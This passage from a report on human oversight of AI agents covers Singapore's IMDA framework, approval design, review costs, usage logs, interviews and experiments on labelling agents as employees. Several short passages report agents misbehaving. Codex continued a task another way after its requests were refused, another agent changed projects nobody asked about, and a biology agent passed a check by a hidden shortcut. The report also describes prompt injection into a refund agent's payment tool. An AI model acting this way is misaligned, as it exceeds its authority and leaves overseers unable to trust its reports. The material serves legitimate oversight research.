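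Ferguson's remarks are not a rule or a court decision, and in April he had told lawmakers that the FTC should not be an overarching AI regulator (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The agency is nevertheless investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers (Associated Press, 2026, *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers*). Zweifel-Keegan expects companies to need unalterable logs that show who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits the company enforced. This is a commentator's prediction, but such logs would help a deployer facing almost any of the claims described above.

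Criminal law may be harder to apply. In Senate testimony described by Zweifel-Keegan, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argued that US hacking laws are poorly equipped to extend liability to agents. The main one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires a person to have accessed a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into another company's system while carrying out a harmless request, there may be no person who intended it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules, while experts doubt that existing law covers rogue agents. Congress is drafting bills.

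### How Singapore's framework assesses risk and divides duties

IMDA's framework contains far more practical detail than these laws, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced the first version in January 2026 and stressed in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that humans are ultimately accountable. IMDA published version 1.5 in May after receiving comments from more than 60 companies, so the advice probably reflects what companies find workable, but they also have an interest in keeping it easy to comply with.

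The first decision is whether to use an agent, because a fixed procedure suits some tasks better. If the retailer's policy is to refund items returned within 30 days, software can check both conditions without a language model. An agent becomes useful when complaints are messy, for instance when a customer received the wrong item and has already given it away.

Deployers then assess how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. Autonomy, the scope of the agent's actions and their reversibility all matter, as described earlier. IMDA adds several other factors:

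- Tolerance for error: a mistake matters more in a financial transaction than in a summary of an internal meeting. It also matters more if many critical processes depend on the agent.
- Sensitive data: an agent with access to personal or confidential data can leak it, and the risk grows if the agent's memory keeps that data between sessions.
- Complexity of the task: an agent is more likely to make mistakes when applying a nuanced data-sharing policy than when extracting action points from a transcript.
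- Outside suppliers: a deployer can usually see and control less of an agent that another company provides or runs.
- Complexity of the system: several agents that make decisions together or hand work to each other can behave in ways that nobody would predict from testing each one alone.

IMDA doesn't assign weights to these factors, so two companies could reasonably rate the same agent differently. To make the assessment more rigorous, it recommends threat modelling, which means working out the steps an attacker might take. Taint tracing helps by following untrusted data through the system. For the refund agent, the retailer would start with the customer's message and trace it through the model and the agent's memory to the payment tool, checking at each point whether an instruction hidden in the message could make the agent pay.

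IMDA also illustrates how an organisation might divide duties among four groups. The last column applies its division to the retailer.

| Group | Main duties | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders, such as the board and department heads | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and the process for escalating problems | Allow the agent to handle refunds but not loans, and decide who hears about a serious failure |
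| Product teams, including designers and engineers | Design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | Check that the payment tool rejects an unreturned item |
| Security teams | Set basic protections and regularly test them by simulating attacks | Send complaints with hidden instructions |
| Users, such as employees who work with the agent | Follow policies, attend training and report problems promptly | Report that the agent keeps misreading exchange requests |

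The illustration mainly divides responsibility for tasks, and someone could complete every task on the list while the agent as a whole remained unsafe. It doesn't specify who has to justify a bad refund to the board, or who may remove an approval checkpoint once the agent is in service. IMDA's separate advice on managing changes partly fills the second gap. Under that advice, small edits to instructions can go through a light review, but a new model or a change in the agent's autonomy may need a full governance review. A critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment straight away.

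Users can fulfil their duties only if they know what the agent does. IMDA wants deployers to tell users which actions the agent can take, how it uses their data and whom to contact if it malfunctions. Employees who use agents in their own work also need training in common failures and enough practice to keep their basic skills. Without that practice, they may be unable to process refunds, for example, when the agent is unavailable.

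### Outside suppliers and agent identity

A deployer that buys an agent remains accountable for using it, so IMDA recommends that its contract with the supplier make clear who is responsible for what. IMDA also recommends that deployers consider terms on security, performance guarantees and data protection. If the supplier leaves a gap, the deployer should reconsider whether the deployment fits the risk it is willing to take.

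Contracts don't help much if the deployer can't see what the agent is doing. IMDA therefore advises asking suppliers to disclose the agent's capabilities and how it handles data. Deployers should also look for features such as access keys that work only for particular functions, a separate identity for each agent, and logs of tool use. If these are missing, the deployer can choose another product, build its own or restrict the agent's task, for example by denying it access to sensitive data.

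In the EU, Article 26 requires deployers to keep only the logs under their control, so a company whose supplier holds all the records might have few logs to keep or to use in investigating a failure. A small retailer may struggle to negotiate better terms with a large software company. If so, its most realistic option is probably to restrict the agent's task.

Logs are informative only if they show which agent acted and on whose behalf. If the refund agent uses a clerk's login, every payment will appear to be the clerk's. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own cryptographically verifiable identity and linking it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The record should also show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. A central register would let the company find agents it no longer needs and remove their access.

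An agent's permissions should last for a limited time or a single session, and the agent shouldn't be able to pass them on. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Otherwise, a clerk allowed to refund up to $100 could ask an agent to refund $1,000.

IMDA acknowledges that current identity systems are not well suited to agents. Many have fixed permissions and assume a single user, whereas an agent may work for several people with different permissions or create further agents to do parts of a task. Linking an agent to a supervising agent establishes accountability only if the chain eventually reaches a person or department that can answer for both.

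In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identifying agents and controlling what they are authorised to do. The paper is an early request for comment and doesn't give deployers a standard to follow.

### Designing approvals that people can use

IMDA recommends requiring a person's approval for four kinds of action:

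- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability.
- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments.
- Unusual actions, such as opening a database unrelated to the agent's work or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions that users choose for themselves, such as purchases above a certain amount.

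The second category, applied literally, would cover every refund, because a refund is a payment. But IMDA's own scale of human involvement includes agents that ask for approval only when a payment exceeds a set amount, so the retailer still has to choose that amount. Checking for unusual actions would also miss a harmful pattern of decisions that each look normal, such as the refused student meetings in Baum and colleagues' example.

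As with other limits, the software should enforce the checkpoint instead of relying on the model to follow instructions. IMDA recommends testing whether an agent seeks approval when it should, and trying forbidden actions before launch to see whether the restrictions work.

Each request for approval should be short and make the risk clear, without long logs or raw data. For a refund, it might read: "Refund $180. Bought 44 days ago; policy allows 30. The warehouse has no record of a return. The payment cannot be recalled." A clerk could make a sensible decision from these facts. "Customer eligible for refund, approve?" is shorter, but it contains only the agent's conclusion.

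IMDA suggests that a confidence score can be useful in a request. But Reid and colleagues note that models can misstate their confidence, so a high score might encourage the clerk to approve a mistake. IMDA also warns that the model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did, so it could mislead the clerk too. Facts from other systems, such as the warehouse's records, are safer evidence because the agent didn't produce them.

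The type of response should also suit the decision. A yes or no is enough for access to a database. If the agent proposes a plan with several steps, letting the reviewer edit it may be more useful than making them accept or reject the whole thing. For high-risk actions, the deployer can require a written reason for approving or rejecting, partly to slow the reviewer down. If reviewers had to do this for hundreds of routine requests, they would probably copy the same reasons each time.

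Reviewing even well-designed requests can become routine, so IMDA advises deployers to audit their reviewers. One measure is the override rate. A low rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping, though confirming it would take something like Mitchell and colleagues' planted errors. IMDA also suggests tracking response times. A clerk who approves 300 refunds in four seconds each, including those with long email threads attached, can't have read them all. Experienced reviewers may still handle simple requests quickly, so it makes sense to compare times for similar cases.

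Deployers can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. This might identify a careless reviewer, but it could also flag a careful one if everyone else approves everything. Someone therefore has to check a sample of decisions against the facts. IMDA doesn't set a normal override rate or response time, and any general figure would be hard to justify because agents and tasks differ so much.

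Automated monitoring can catch some of what people miss. The deployer can set alerts for events such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should pause the agent until someone has reviewed it. IMDA also suggests using agents to monitor other agents, which helps with the volume of activity but means people must supervise the monitoring agents too.

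IMDA recommends refusing an agent's action by default when no supervisor can be reached, or when the action is new and the company has no approval policy for it. IMDA gives no reason for the rule, but if silence counted as consent, a network fault would remove every checkpoint at once, and an attacker could get a payment through by sending it at night or flooding reviewers with requests. Refusing usually only causes a delay, such as a customer waiting until morning for a refund, whereas the retailer might never recover a fraudulent payment. The rule works less well when delay is dangerous, such as when an agent needs permission to shut down an overheating machine. For these cases, the deployer should choose a safe fallback in advance and have someone on call.

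NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is much more general. It asks organisations to define roles for overseeing AI systems, and to define, assess and document their oversight processes. UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity adapted the framework to agents in a 2026 profile. The EU, NIST and IMDA all want organisations to assign oversight deliberately instead of assuming somebody will notice a problem. Of the three, IMDA gives the most help to a manager deciding what a reviewer will see on the screen.

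### When a review is worth its cost

None of these texts sets the refund amount above which the retailer should have someone check it, but a simple calculation can help. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *d* the share of errors that the reviewer catches and *c* the cost of one review. On average, a review prevents a loss of *p* × *L* × *d*, so it pays for itself if that is more than *c*. The residual risk after review is *p* × *L* × (1 − *d*).

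The table compares two invented actions, issuing a $50 refund and deleting a database, which would cost $500,000 if done by mistake. In both cases, a review costs $2 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors.

| Per action | $50 refund | $500,000 deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of error | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss without review | $1.00 | $500 |
| Loss prevented by review | $0.80 | $400 |
| Residual risk | $0.20 | $100 |
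| Cost of review | $2.00 | $2 |
| Net benefit of review | −$1.20 | $398 |

The refund is 20 times as likely to be wrong as the deletion, but reviewing it wastes money because even a perfect reviewer would save only $1 for every $2 spent. Reviewing the deletion would be worthwhile even if a proper check took an hour and cost $100.

The same formula gives a threshold for refunds. With a 2% error rate and 80% detection, a $2 review breaks even at $125, since 0.02 × $125 × 0.8 = $2. The retailer could let the agent pay smaller refunds without review and audit a sample later. This calculation assumes that the agent makes errors as often on large refunds as on small ones and that reviewers never reject a valid claim. It also counts only the retailer's money. If the agent wrongly refuses a $50 refund, the customer bears the loss, so the retailer could save money by not reviewing refusals, but it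 would treat its customers badly.

The result also depends on how attentive the reviewer is. Suppose the person who checks deletions becomes tired and catches only 30% of errors instead of 80%. The review then prevents an average loss of $150 per deletion instead of $400, and the remaining risk rises from $100 to $350. The review is still worth its $2 cost, but a deployer who assumes 80% detection will underestimate the remaining risk by $250 per deletion. If the reviewer is tired because the same job includes checking hundreds of $50 refunds, those checks do more harm than the table shows, and removing them could make the deletions safer.

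Averages are a poor guide if a single mistake could ruin the company. A business that couldn't survive losing $500,000 has good reason to spend far more than the formula justifies, even if the expected loss is only $500. Reducing the loss may also work better than finding a more attentive reviewer. If a tested backup cut the cost of a mistaken deletion to $5,000, the expected loss would fall to $5 per deletion without any review, compared with $100 after a good reviewer's check.

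## What surveys, interviews and usage data show about oversight in practice

Whether a review is worth the effort depends on how carefully people do it, which the laws and frameworks don't measure. Researchers have studied this through software logs, surveys and interviews, and by spending time with people who use agents. Most of them studied programmers, who adopted agents early and can test an agent's work by running it. Oversight may well be harder in jobs such as paying refunds.

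### What the logs of coding agents record

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's Claude models from late 2025 and early 2026. Some come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish. Others come from the interface that outside companies use to build agents on its models, where Anthropic can see individual tool calls, such as one edit to a file, but cannot link them into sessions.

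At the time, Claude Code asked the user to approve each action unless the user changed that setting. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it run without any approvals about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions became more common too. People with around ten sessions stopped the agent in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

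Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving every action (human in the loop) to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary (human on the loop). That fits the data, since someone who has just approved an action has little reason to interrupt it. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and the default setting pushed newcomers towards approving each action. Some interruptions have little to do with safety, such as the 17% that happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Even experienced users let about 91 in 100 turns run uninterrupted, and the logs don't show whether they were watching.

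Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from under 25 minutes in late September 2025, and few people would watch a screen for that long. Stepping in late also matters less for code than for payments, because a programmer can usually undo a bad edit, but a clerk who interrupts the refund agent a minute late may not get the money back.

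To study outside companies' agents, Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic's staff checked the method and found that Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a person when none was involved, so 73% is probably too high. But companies might also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it, and the figure would miss those reviews. People were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks but only 67% for the most complex.

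More recent figures suggest that people scrutinize plans more closely than single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and about twelve when the user seemed expert in the task. Concentrating on the plan is a sensible use of limited attention, provided the agent follows it.

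Nobody outside Anthropic can check these logs, and the company had a reason to publish the 97% figure. It was announcing that a program would take over approvals on its individual and team plans, allowing most actions and blocking those it classed as risky, so the figures describe a default that many users no longer have. Anthropic suggests that many users click through without reading. The count is more reliable than that explanation, because most requests concern harmless, routine commands that a careful reviewer would also approve, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that the reviewer is tired. OpenAI reports that even its automated reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions for which its coding agent, Codex, needed permission in a sample of internal work from March 2026.

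### How far agents go before someone steps in

Outside programming, the best evidence comes from the people who build agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 of them and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The main results cover 86 systems in service or being piloted, in fields such as banking, technology and corporate services. Respondents could skip questions, so the number of answers varies by question.

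Of 60 systems, 68% took no more than about ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, the builders had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get approval from insurers, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each stage but cannot change the order or add a stage.

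Other teams limited the actions their agents could take. For instance, an agent that investigates software failures writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Reliability was the builders' main difficulty, and many dealt with it by giving their agents less to do.

Only 31 respondents said how they check outputs. People check them in 74% of these systems, another model does in 52% and fixed rules do in 42%, and many systems use more than one method. The 74% also includes systems whose answers experts assess during development, so it is not the share of agents with an approval checkpoint.

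Some teams combine the methods well. A model scores its confidence in each answer, and experts review the low-scoring answers plus a random sample of the high-scoring ones. Without that sample, experts would never see wrong answers that scored high.

Pan and colleagues recruited through agent conferences, an online course and their professional networks, and could interview only teams whose employers allowed it. The sample therefore leans towards engaged builders whose agents reached at least a pilot. The percentages are also a year old, and the researchers warn against treating them as fixed rates. In addition, a builder can report that a person steps in after ten steps without knowing what that person does next.

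### How developers describe their own supervision

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits for the agent before starting, drafted plans with it, occasionally watched it work, and reviewed the result.

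The developers rarely watched the agent in real time, and most never made a point of reading its account of its reasoning. The researchers think this is because the developers had already broken the work into small tasks that the agent finished quickly. They noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as a task taking too long. Correcting an agent halfway through often failed, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

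The developers talked most about reviewing the result. They found it harder to understand code they hadn't written, and whenever the agent fixed one fault they had to look through everything again in case it had changed something else. They coped by taking four shortcuts:

- They judged the agent's work by its plan, assuming that it had kept to the plan.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, although a test finds only the faults it tests for.
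- They skimmed the output, or the agent's own summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent where they lacked the knowledge to check it. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he or she hadn't known a month earlier, after reading lines that "looked legit".

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems right for low-stakes work, and the developers did adjust their effort to the stakes. One read and approved every line of code going into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. The fourth shortcut is the most worrying because it removes the check where the developer is least likely to notice a mistake.

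In a larger and more recent study of permission requests, *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third had become less careful over time.

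People reported being more careful when more was at stake. When an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges, 76.6% checked the request more closely, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Deadlines could override these habits. One interviewee with three hours to deliver a piece of work described testing the result and shipping it without reading anything.

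One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Another agent had access to a whole workspace and changed projects that its user hadn't mentioned. A log would show both agents acting within their permissions, so an auditor would need to know what the user had asked for to tell whether an agent had done too much.

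*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of people who supervise coding agents, found that developers handed review to other agents more often than any other supervisory task. Some then reviewed the work themselves as well, because they believed that people and agents catch different kinds of error.

### Checking an agent's work in a biology laboratory

Interviews depend on what people remember and choose to mention, but Passi and Singh saw particular errors through fieldwork with a team that tests agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary tasks in computational biology. The team gives the agents repeatable tasks and examines the results, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching them continuously.

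In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies under a small light to compare their speed with the light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed and then average those figures across the group. The agent produced a tidy file and passed because its numbers fell within the permitted margin of error.

The researchers discovered that the agent had used a single fly to represent them all only when they audited its steps. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so checking the answer more carefully would not have exposed the shortcut. Suppose three flies move at 4, 10 and 16 millimetres a second. The correct average is 10, and an agent that looks only at the second fly also gets 10. With different flies, the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer.

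The second case concerns monitoring. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (leg on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). The lead researcher used simple graphs to check whether the analysis still made sense. The first graph showed the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines move together, something has already gone wrong and the labels will be useless.

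The next graph showed the leg's speed, smoothed to remove noise, with a line marking the cutoff between stance and swing. Shading marked when the fly was walking, because the stance and swing labels are meaningless when it is standing still or grooming.

These graphs still might not show a small error. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent moves data between the two without adjusting for this, every label shifts by one frame of video, but the program runs without an error message and the graph looks plausible.

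The retailer could use a similar check, comparing the number of refunds its agent pays each day with the number of parcels the warehouse receives. A hundred refunds against 60 parcels would be a reason to look closer. Matching totals would not rule out refunds to the wrong customers.

The team also disagreed about how much of the method to put in the instructions. Brief instructions left the agent to choose a method, which exposed its bad assumptions. Detailed ones helped it succeed, but the supervising scientist worried that they could "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that a pass would be weak evidence of the agent's own ability. In one small experiment the agent did slightly worse with brief instructions, but the detailed ones cost more to run. Similarly, if a deployer's engineers write careful instructions for a trial and busy staff write hasty ones afterwards, the trial will overstate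 how well the agent performs in everyday use.

Passi and Singh chose these cases, all from one laboratory, to illustrate an argument. The cases are good evidence of how an error can go unnoticed when the result is acceptable, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Whether each agent has an owner

The developer who supervises a coding agent is usually the person who started it, but in a large company an agent may keep running after its creator has changed jobs. For *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten specialists in AI governance and related fields at companies that were expanding their use of agents. The interviewees feared "agent sprawl", in which employees use simple tools to create thousands of agents that nobody keeps track of. Almost all wanted a register of agents showing who owns each one, where it runs and whether it is still active.

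One interviewee in healthcare explained how an agent can spread access to patients' records. An employee who is allowed to see the records creates an agent, which has the same access as its creator. The employee then shares the agent with a colleague who isn't allowed to see the records, and the colleague can get them by asking the agent. If a register named the creator as the agent's owner, investigators would know whom to question first, but the register wouldn't prevent the leak. Other interviewees worried about an agent that keeps giving itself tasks when no one is clearly responsible for switching it off.

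Elsayed and Jones also draw on a survey that asked 370 executives involved in AI governance what they would need to trust agents' decisions. Of these executives, 80.2% rated automatic blocks on actions that break company policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, the paper gives only the share who chose the top rating, 40%, so that figure can't be directly compared with the other two.

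These questions don't measure whether agents have owners. An executive can consider an audit trail critical without having one. The interviews show that governance staff see agents without owners as a problem, but they don't show how many agents lack owners.

Elsayed and Jones work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Surveys from companies that sell security or governance products are weak evidence on this subject, because the seller benefits if the problem looks large and chooses the questions, the respondents and which results to publish. For example, asking executives whether they worry about agents without owners encourages them to say yes.

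A better survey would pick 50 agents at random from a company's systems and ask who could switch each one off today. The sample would have to come from access records as well as the official register, since an agent that nobody owns is unlikely to be registered.

Builders seem to prioritize technical performance over governance. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 38% put performance first and only 3% put governance first. Their employers may still assign governance to another department.

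### Where self-reports and logs differ

Salerno and colleagues asked people about several habits that Anthropic can count. The table sets the answers beside the logs.

| | Salerno and colleagues: what people say | Anthropic: what the logs record |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests | 47.7% of people read them carefully | Users approve 97% of requests |
| Working without checks | 20.6% of people approve by default | 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks off |
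| Change with experience | 33.6% of people have become less careful | Sessions with full auto-approval rise from about 20% to over 40% |
| Stepping in | 69.2% of people interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | Users interrupt 5% to 9% of turns |

The two columns differ less than they appear to. The survey counts people, while the logs count requests, sessions and turns, so someone who uses an agent all day affects the logs far more than an occasional user does. People who read carefully may still approve nearly everything, and someone who interrupts "when necessary" may do so once a week. The survey also reached volunteers who use various companies' agents, while the logs cover only Claude Code.

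Self-reports probably still make oversight look better than it is. In the same survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but only 47.7% made the more specific claim that they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues also suspect that more than a third of people have grown careless, because respondents may not notice their own carelessness or admit to it.

Both kinds of evidence show that users check individual actions less as they gain experience, but the suggested reasons differ. Anthropic emphasises growing trust and a change in how users oversee the software. Salerno and colleagues' interviewees also mention boredom, deadlines and the large number of requests. Because a log records the same click whatever the reason for approval, Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a sign that the user wants such actions approved automatically.

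### Errors that nobody noticed

Surveys and approval logs cannot show how many errors nobody noticed. People can report only the mistakes they found, and a log entry for an approved action looks the same whether the action was right or wrong. *Hedwig* (2026), a paper proposing a system that adjusts how often coding agents consult their users, surveyed 21 experienced users. Their most common worry, mentioned by 13 of them, was subtle bugs that pass review.

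Anthropic has tried to find missed harm directly. It had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, judging how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, so people had let some damaging actions through. The rate was 2.4% in flagged sessions where software did the checking.

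But these are shares of sessions that already looked suspicious, so they don't give an error rate for ordinary use. They also exclude any harm that the safety systems failed to flag. Users also chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work.

Outside programming, people may discover mistakes very late. Pan and colleagues note that builders of insurance agents can learn of an error only through its consequences, such as a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment. By then it may be hard to trace the harm to one decision among thousands.

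Companies and researchers describe how an agent's actions are recorded far more often than how people can stop the agent, repair damage or challenge a result. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers. Of these, 37 clearly describe how the system records what an agent does. Only six make clear where in the work someone could stop the agent, two how to repair the damage, and one how an affected person could challenge the result. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail, and companies may have safeguards they don't publish, so the counts don't show how common these safeguards are.

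When people can't challenge an agent's results, the process is less fair and errors are harder to find. If the refund agent rejects a valid claim, the retailer's logs show a completed case, and the customer may be the only person who knows about the error.

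## Experiments on supervision and shared responsibility

Researchers can count the errors people miss by planting the errors themselves. To learn what makes people miss more, they can give everyone the same work but describe it differently to randomly assigned groups. If one group then catches fewer errors, the description is probably the cause.

### Calling an agent an employee

A 2026 experiment by Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's research institute, tested whether managers check work less carefully when it comes from an "AI employee". According to BCG's summary of *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, by Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, the study of more than 1,200 managers found that they identified 18% fewer errors when work carried this label. The share of accountability that fell on individual managers was also 9 percentage points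 lower, and the AI's share was 8 points higher.

*Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a working paper by Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), found such effects only among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, so these figures don't apply to most of the managers.

The team surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources (HR) and finance, most of them in the United States. About a week later, 857 took part in the experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Each participant had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budget reports.

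The researchers gave three groups the same documents but described their authorship differently. In the first group's version, the participants had drafted the documents with an AI tool. In the second, the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to the participants and appeared on their department's organization chart. In the third, the author was a human employee called Alex.

The main measure of accuracy, called F1, combines precision (the share of flagged items that really are errors) and recall (the share of errors that the manager flags):

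F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags ten items, seven of them correctly. Precision is 70%, recall is 35% and F1 is about 0.47. The managers in the experiment performed at about this level. Those checking the AI tool's work caught 41% of the errors on average, and most errors got through regardless of how the work was labeled. In the earlier refund calculation, a $2 review broke even at $125 if the reviewer caught 80% of errors. At 41%, the break-even point rises to about $244.

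The table shows what changed when the researchers described the author as an AI employee instead of an AI tool. All figures are in percentage points, with F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | All managers | Companies without agents on the chart | Companies with agents on the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | −0.4 | +1.5 | −6.9 |
| Requests for a second reviewer, when asking had a cost | +2.6 | −3.1 | +22.1 |
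| Accountability managers assigned to themselves | −1.7 | +0.5 | −9.3 |
| Accountability they assigned to the AI | +3.2 | +1.7 | +8.4 |

None of the differences for all managers is statistically significant at the 5% level. In companies with agents on the chart, accuracy fell from 44 to about 37, the 16% drop that the working paper reports. Recall in those companies fell from 37% to about 30%, roughly a fifth, so BCG's 18% probably describes the same managers. The 9 and 8 points certainly match the results for those managers.

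Only 23% of the surveyed managers worked at such companies. If they returned for the experiment at the same rate as everyone else, there were about 60 of them per label, which makes the estimates imprecise. The evidence that the label's effect on accountability differs between the two kinds of company is particularly weak, because the difference is significant only at the 10% level.

Wiles and colleagues could assign the label at random, but they could not randomly assign managers to companies. Companies with agents on the organizational chart tend to be larger, and the managers from them were more junior. The researchers checked whether company size, being in the technology industry or daily AI use could explain the pattern. None of these did, though some other difference still might.

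The descriptions also differed in how long the AI had been in use. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool, while those in the employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. It is sensible to check a new tool more closely than a colleague of six months, so the experiment shows the effect of the whole description, and the word "employee" may account for only part of it.

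Managers who thought they were supervising ALEX-3 in these companies also asked for a second reviewer more often. Asking was often the right decision, although Kropp calls it "passing the buck" in an interview with Rogelberg (2026), *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*. The experiment rewarded managers for asking if they had caught fewer than half the errors and penalised them if they had caught more, and the average manager caught fewer than half. These managers did a worse job of checking, but the AI-employee label made their requests match their performance better. The extra reviews would still take up colleagues' time.

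Some press coverage goes beyond the working paper's findings. Rogelberg reports that the AI-employee group worried more about losing their jobs and had less trust in how their companies would use AI. The working paper finds no effect of the label on worries about job security. It does find a correlation in which managers whose leaders describe AI as a teammate tend to worry more and trust less. HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* describes a later version of the paper, from July, which still reports the 16% drop and little effect on most managers.

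### The label and the management practice

Several writers recommend treating agents more like employees. In *To Scale AI Agents Successfully, Think of Them Like Team Members*, Telang, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) argue that success depends more on an organisation's readiness and controls than on installing the software. They recommend giving each agent its own identity, limited permissions, an audit trail and a clear owner, and increasing its autonomy gradually. A company that treats an agent as ordinary software might skip these steps.

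In *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, Fuller (2026) also recommends evaluating agents regularly against clear standards, with people remaining responsible for oversight and risk. He argues that treating agents this way helps staff understand what they contribute. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* describes a related proposal to appoint an "agent manager", who would set performance measures, check outputs for accuracy and bias, and audit whether decisions follow company policy.

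These practices do not require calling the agent an employee. The retailer could give its refund agent an owner, a $125 payment limit and a monthly audit while still calling it "the refund agent". An organisation chart can also direct attention to people. According to Fortune (2026), the software company ClickUp has a chart that lists every agent beside the person who owns it. The owner has to make sure the agent works as intended, and the agent messages the owner when it needs information.

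The critics agree with much of this. Wiles told HRD that every agent should have a human owner who is responsible if it does something wrong. Kropp told Rogelberg that companies can name their agents and put them on the chart, provided they manage how this changes people's behaviour. The real disagreement is about whether the comparison with an employee helps staff accept agents or encourages them to blame the software. One manager told the researchers how colleagues talk about an agent called Kevin: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?" (Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, recounts the interview.)

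Wiles and colleagues found that the label did not make managers more willing to adopt AI. But about 90% of the tool group already wanted to adopt it, which left little room for an increase. Fuller's argument might still hold for more reluctant staff.

Naming a manager to supervise an agent may not be enough. ALEX-3 reported directly to the manager taking part, and accuracy still fell in the companies with agents on the chart. However, managers were not told that they would have to answer for errors they missed. Wiles and colleagues recommend telling them so explicitly, setting minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes decisions, and ensuring that a second review adds to the first instead of replacing it. These recommendations are reasonable, but the experiment didn't test them. A direct test of the first would give all managers the same agent and tell only half of them, before they started,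 that they would have to explain any error they approved.

### Approving and checking an agent's work

Automation bias was a concern long before language models. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which people's reliance on automated systems depended on trust, workload and the system's reliability. Recent experiments test whether the same is true when people supervise agents.

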